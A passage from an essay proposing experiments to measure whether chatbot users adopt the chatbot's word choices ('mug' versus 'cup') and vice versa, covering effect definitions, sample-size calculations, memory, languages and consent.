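4. Software collects the users' own wording throughout. It drops anything they pasted or accepted from autocomplete, long stretches that match the chatbot's text, and questions about the word itself, such as "Why do you call it a mug?"

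If A and B are the two words in a pair, the effect is:

*effect on users at delay t = P(user writes A, if assigned A) − P(user writes A, if assigned B)*

If "mug" is written by 56 percent of the people assigned "mug" and 44 percent of those assigned "cup", the effect is 12 percentage points. Because the software chose the words at random, the two groups should, on average, have the same topics and earlier habits. A third group, whose chatbot avoids both words, would show how much of the 12 points comes from each word.

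Researchers would measure the effect in three settings. In the same chat, they would record which word the user chooses the next time they name the thing. In later chats, they would check again a day, a week and a month after the chatbot stopped using the word. For conversations with other people, they could use messages that participants agree to share, or a phone call with an interviewer who doesn't know which words each participant was assigned and avoids both alternatives. A study of this length is practical, since researchers in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

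Some users may never mention a cup, and if the assigned word affects how often people bring up the subject, those who do are no longer comparable across groups. For example, a chatbot that says "death tax" might put some people off discussing the tax, and those who still discussed it would look unusually willing to use the phrase. Asking every participant to describe the same pictures at fixed times would avoid this problem, but the setting would be less natural.

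Never using the other word is also unnatural for a chatbot, as it was in Yakura's experiment. In a second version, the chatbot would have to use the assigned word until the user typed the other one, and could then switch. The effect would probably be smaller, but closer to what happens in ordinary use.

### Measuring the other direction

Researchers can't tell users which word to type without changing what they are studying, but they can edit a copy of a conversation. Blevins and colleagues had models continue existing dialogues, and the same method works here. Researchers would take a real chat, make one copy in which the user says "cup" and another in which the user says "mug", and have the model write the next reply to each many times. The copies differ in nothing else, so topic and length can't explain a difference between the replies:

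*effect on the model at delay t = P(model writes A, if the user wrote A) − P(model writes A, if the user wrote B)*

The model must be free to choose its words in this part of the study. The number of times it sees the user's word should also match the number of times users saw the chatbot's. The asymmetry is then:

*asymmetry at delay t = effect on users at t − effect on the model at t*

Suppose the results came out like this, in percentage points:

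| | Effect on users | Effect on the model | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chat | 12 | 45 | −33 |
| New chat a day later, memory off | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| New chat a month later, memory off | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The numbers are invented, except for the model's score of zero in a new chat, which follows from its lack of memory. The model adopts far more of its partner's wording than users do, but keeps none of it. Averaging over all delays would hide that the difference between model and users changes sign. Dividing each later effect by the effect in the original chat allows a direct comparison of persistence. Users would have kept 2 of their 12 points after a month, or about 17 percent.

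The total influence of a word choice depends on how many people encounter it as well as how much it affects each of them. If a chatbot that said "mug" instead of "cup" made its users 2 percentage points more likely to say "mug" to other people, then among a million users, about 20,000 more would do so. A user who says "cup" normally influences the chatbot's wording only in that user's own chats.

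To find out whether a word spreads beyond the chatbot's users, researchers would have to test the users' colleagues and friends. They would need to assign the same words to everyone in a workplace, so that chatbots said "mug" in some offices and "cup" in others, and then compare the people in each group of offices who don't use the chatbot. If half of an office had chatbots that said "mug" and the other half had chatbots that said "cup", colleagues would pick up both words from each other, and the measured effect would shrink most when the spread was strongest.

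### How many users it would take

Effects on conversations with other people may be small. To detect a difference *d* between two groups when about a share *p* of people use the word, a study needs roughly:

*users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a difference of one percentage point around a base rate of 50 percent requires 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,200 independent users per group. A difference of five points requires only about 1,600 because *d* is squared.

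Observing each user more often helps less than one might expect, because people tend to stick to a word. If *k* observations of the same user on the same pair have a correlation *r*, the number of users falls only by this factor:

*(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k*

With ten observations and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. Even thousands of observations per user couldn't bring it below 0.5. Using many pairs works much better because the software draws a new word for each pair, so twenty pairs give nearly twenty separate experiments on the same person.

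| What each user provides | Users needed in total |
|---|---|
| One observation of one pair | 78,400 |
| Ten observations of one pair, correlation 0.9 | 71,300 |
| Ten observations of one pair, correlation 0.5 | 43,100 |
| One observation of each of 20 pairs | 3,900 |

The last figure rises somewhat if some users are much more impressionable than others. It also applies only to those 20 pairs. If the true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of three points, a study would need at least 71 pairs to detect an average effect of one point on words in general, no matter how many users it had.

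If the word each user preferred in the first week has a correlation of 0.7 with the word they choose later, adjusting for that first preference cuts the number of users the study needs roughly in half. Assigning words to whole workplaces instead of individual users increases the number needed. With 50 people in each workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the study needs about 3.5 times as many people.

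In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. They planned the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 15 percentage points for a word that half of people use. With 20 pairs of words, a trial of the same size could detect an average effect of about 2 points within the same chat. Most researchers could therefore measure adoption within a chat, but they would probably need a company's help to detect an effect of a fraction of a point on later conversations with friends.

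These calculations give an average across users. They can't show how impressionable a particular person is, and neither can the observational measures. Gao and colleagues had to pool speakers by role because most pairs in their data had exchanged too few turns to be scored separately.

### Choosing words, partners and languages

The word pairs should range from neutral to loaded, and people outside the study should rate beforehand how strongly each word suggests an opinion. If users resist loaded words, entrainment should weaken as the rating rises. It might also depend on what users already think, so researchers would have to ask their opinions before assigning "death tax" or "estate tax".

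Loaded words are often rare, which makes a change in their use look easier to detect than it is. If 5 percent of people would say "death tax" anyway, detecting a one-point rise takes only about 7,400 users per group. But that rise means a fifth more people saying it, a much larger relative change than a rise from 50 to 51 percent.

To learn whether people adopt more from a chatbot than from each other, researchers would have to run the same experiment with human partners. Participants could chat by text in pairs while software changes "cup" to "mug" in messages before they reach the reader. As in the word game that Cazalets and colleagues used, the label describing the partner as a "person" or "AI" should be correct only half the time. This comparison needs more data, because detecting a one-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many observations as detecting a single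 one-point effect.

The chatbot's memory needs a separate experiment. Akbulut and colleagues gave one version of their model a running summary of earlier sessions, but not another. They found that several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. They did not study word choice, where memory could matter more. With memory on, the model might still say "cup" to a user a month later, and the zeros in the table above would disappear. Or the summary might replace the user's "cup" with "mug" and permanently lose the original word. Researchers could turn memory on for a random half of users and check which word the summaries contain.

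Many participants will also use other chatbots. Random assignment should leave both groups with the same mix of these, so this doesn't bias the comparison. But the study would only measure what happens when one of a person's chatbots switches words, and the effect could be much larger if all of them did. Asking participants which other chatbots they use, and how often, would give a rough idea of the difference.

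To extend the study to other languages, native speakers would have to choose new pairs for each language and region rather than translate the existing list. Blevins found nouns with synonyms in a database that didn't cover Russian or Turkish, so for those languages she could only use the most frequent nouns. Some synonyms also differ in grammatical gender, so a German chatbot that switches from *das Auto* to *der Wagen* ("the car") has to change the article and adjective endings too. In Spanish, a car is usually a *coche* in Madrid and a *carro* in Bogotá, so users might notice the other region's word at once and take it as a sign of where the chatbot comes from.

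### Consent and access to the logs

Participants who know that a study is about "mug" and "cup" will monitor their word choice. Researchers could tell them that the chatbot's wording will vary and that the study concerns how people write, then explain the rest at the end. Akbulut and colleagues did something similar. At the end of their study, they told participants which version each had used and offered to delete all their data. For loaded words, the explanation should name the word and its alternatives, since a participant may have adopted a political phrase without knowing why.

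Researchers once reduced the number of positive or negative posts in Facebook users' feeds to see whether the users' own posts would change. The users learned of the experiment only afterwards, and *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, written by journal editors, describes the public outcry that followed. The editors say online research raises questions about whether a study needed approval from an ethics committee, whether participants gave informed consent, and how aware they were that researchers might use their data.

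Ferrara and Yang had similar concerns about manipulating what people see on a massive scale, so in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015) they observed Twitter users for a week and compared them with a statistical baseline. This avoids the ethical problem but makes it hard again to separate influence from similarity. A small experiment with people who agreed to take part seems better than a secret one on millions or an observational study that can't tell influence from similarity.

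Measuring spillover raises a further problem, because messages to friends also contain the words of the friends, who haven't consented to the study. Software on the participant's device could count how often the participant wrote "mug" or "cup" and send only the counts to the researchers. The researchers then couldn't check the text for quotations or jokes, so they would first need to test the software thoroughly on messages from volunteers. A picture task or an interview would avoid the problem.

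The companies that run the large chatbots hold most of the logs, and only they can change what their models say to ordinary users. Outside researchers can build their own interface to a company's model, as Riedl and colleagues did, but they must then recruit users. They can also analyse chats that users chose to share, as Blevins did, but the words in those chats were not randomly assigned.

Two groups of 39,200 would be a tiny sample for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and it could run the whole experiment in a few weeks. It would learn which words its users pick up most easily, and it could use that knowledge to steer their vocabulary. It would also have little reason to publish an embarrassing result. The company could assign the words under a plan published in advance, with consent from the users and approval from an outside ethics board. Independent researchers would receive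 the counts for each group and have the right to publish them whatever the result.
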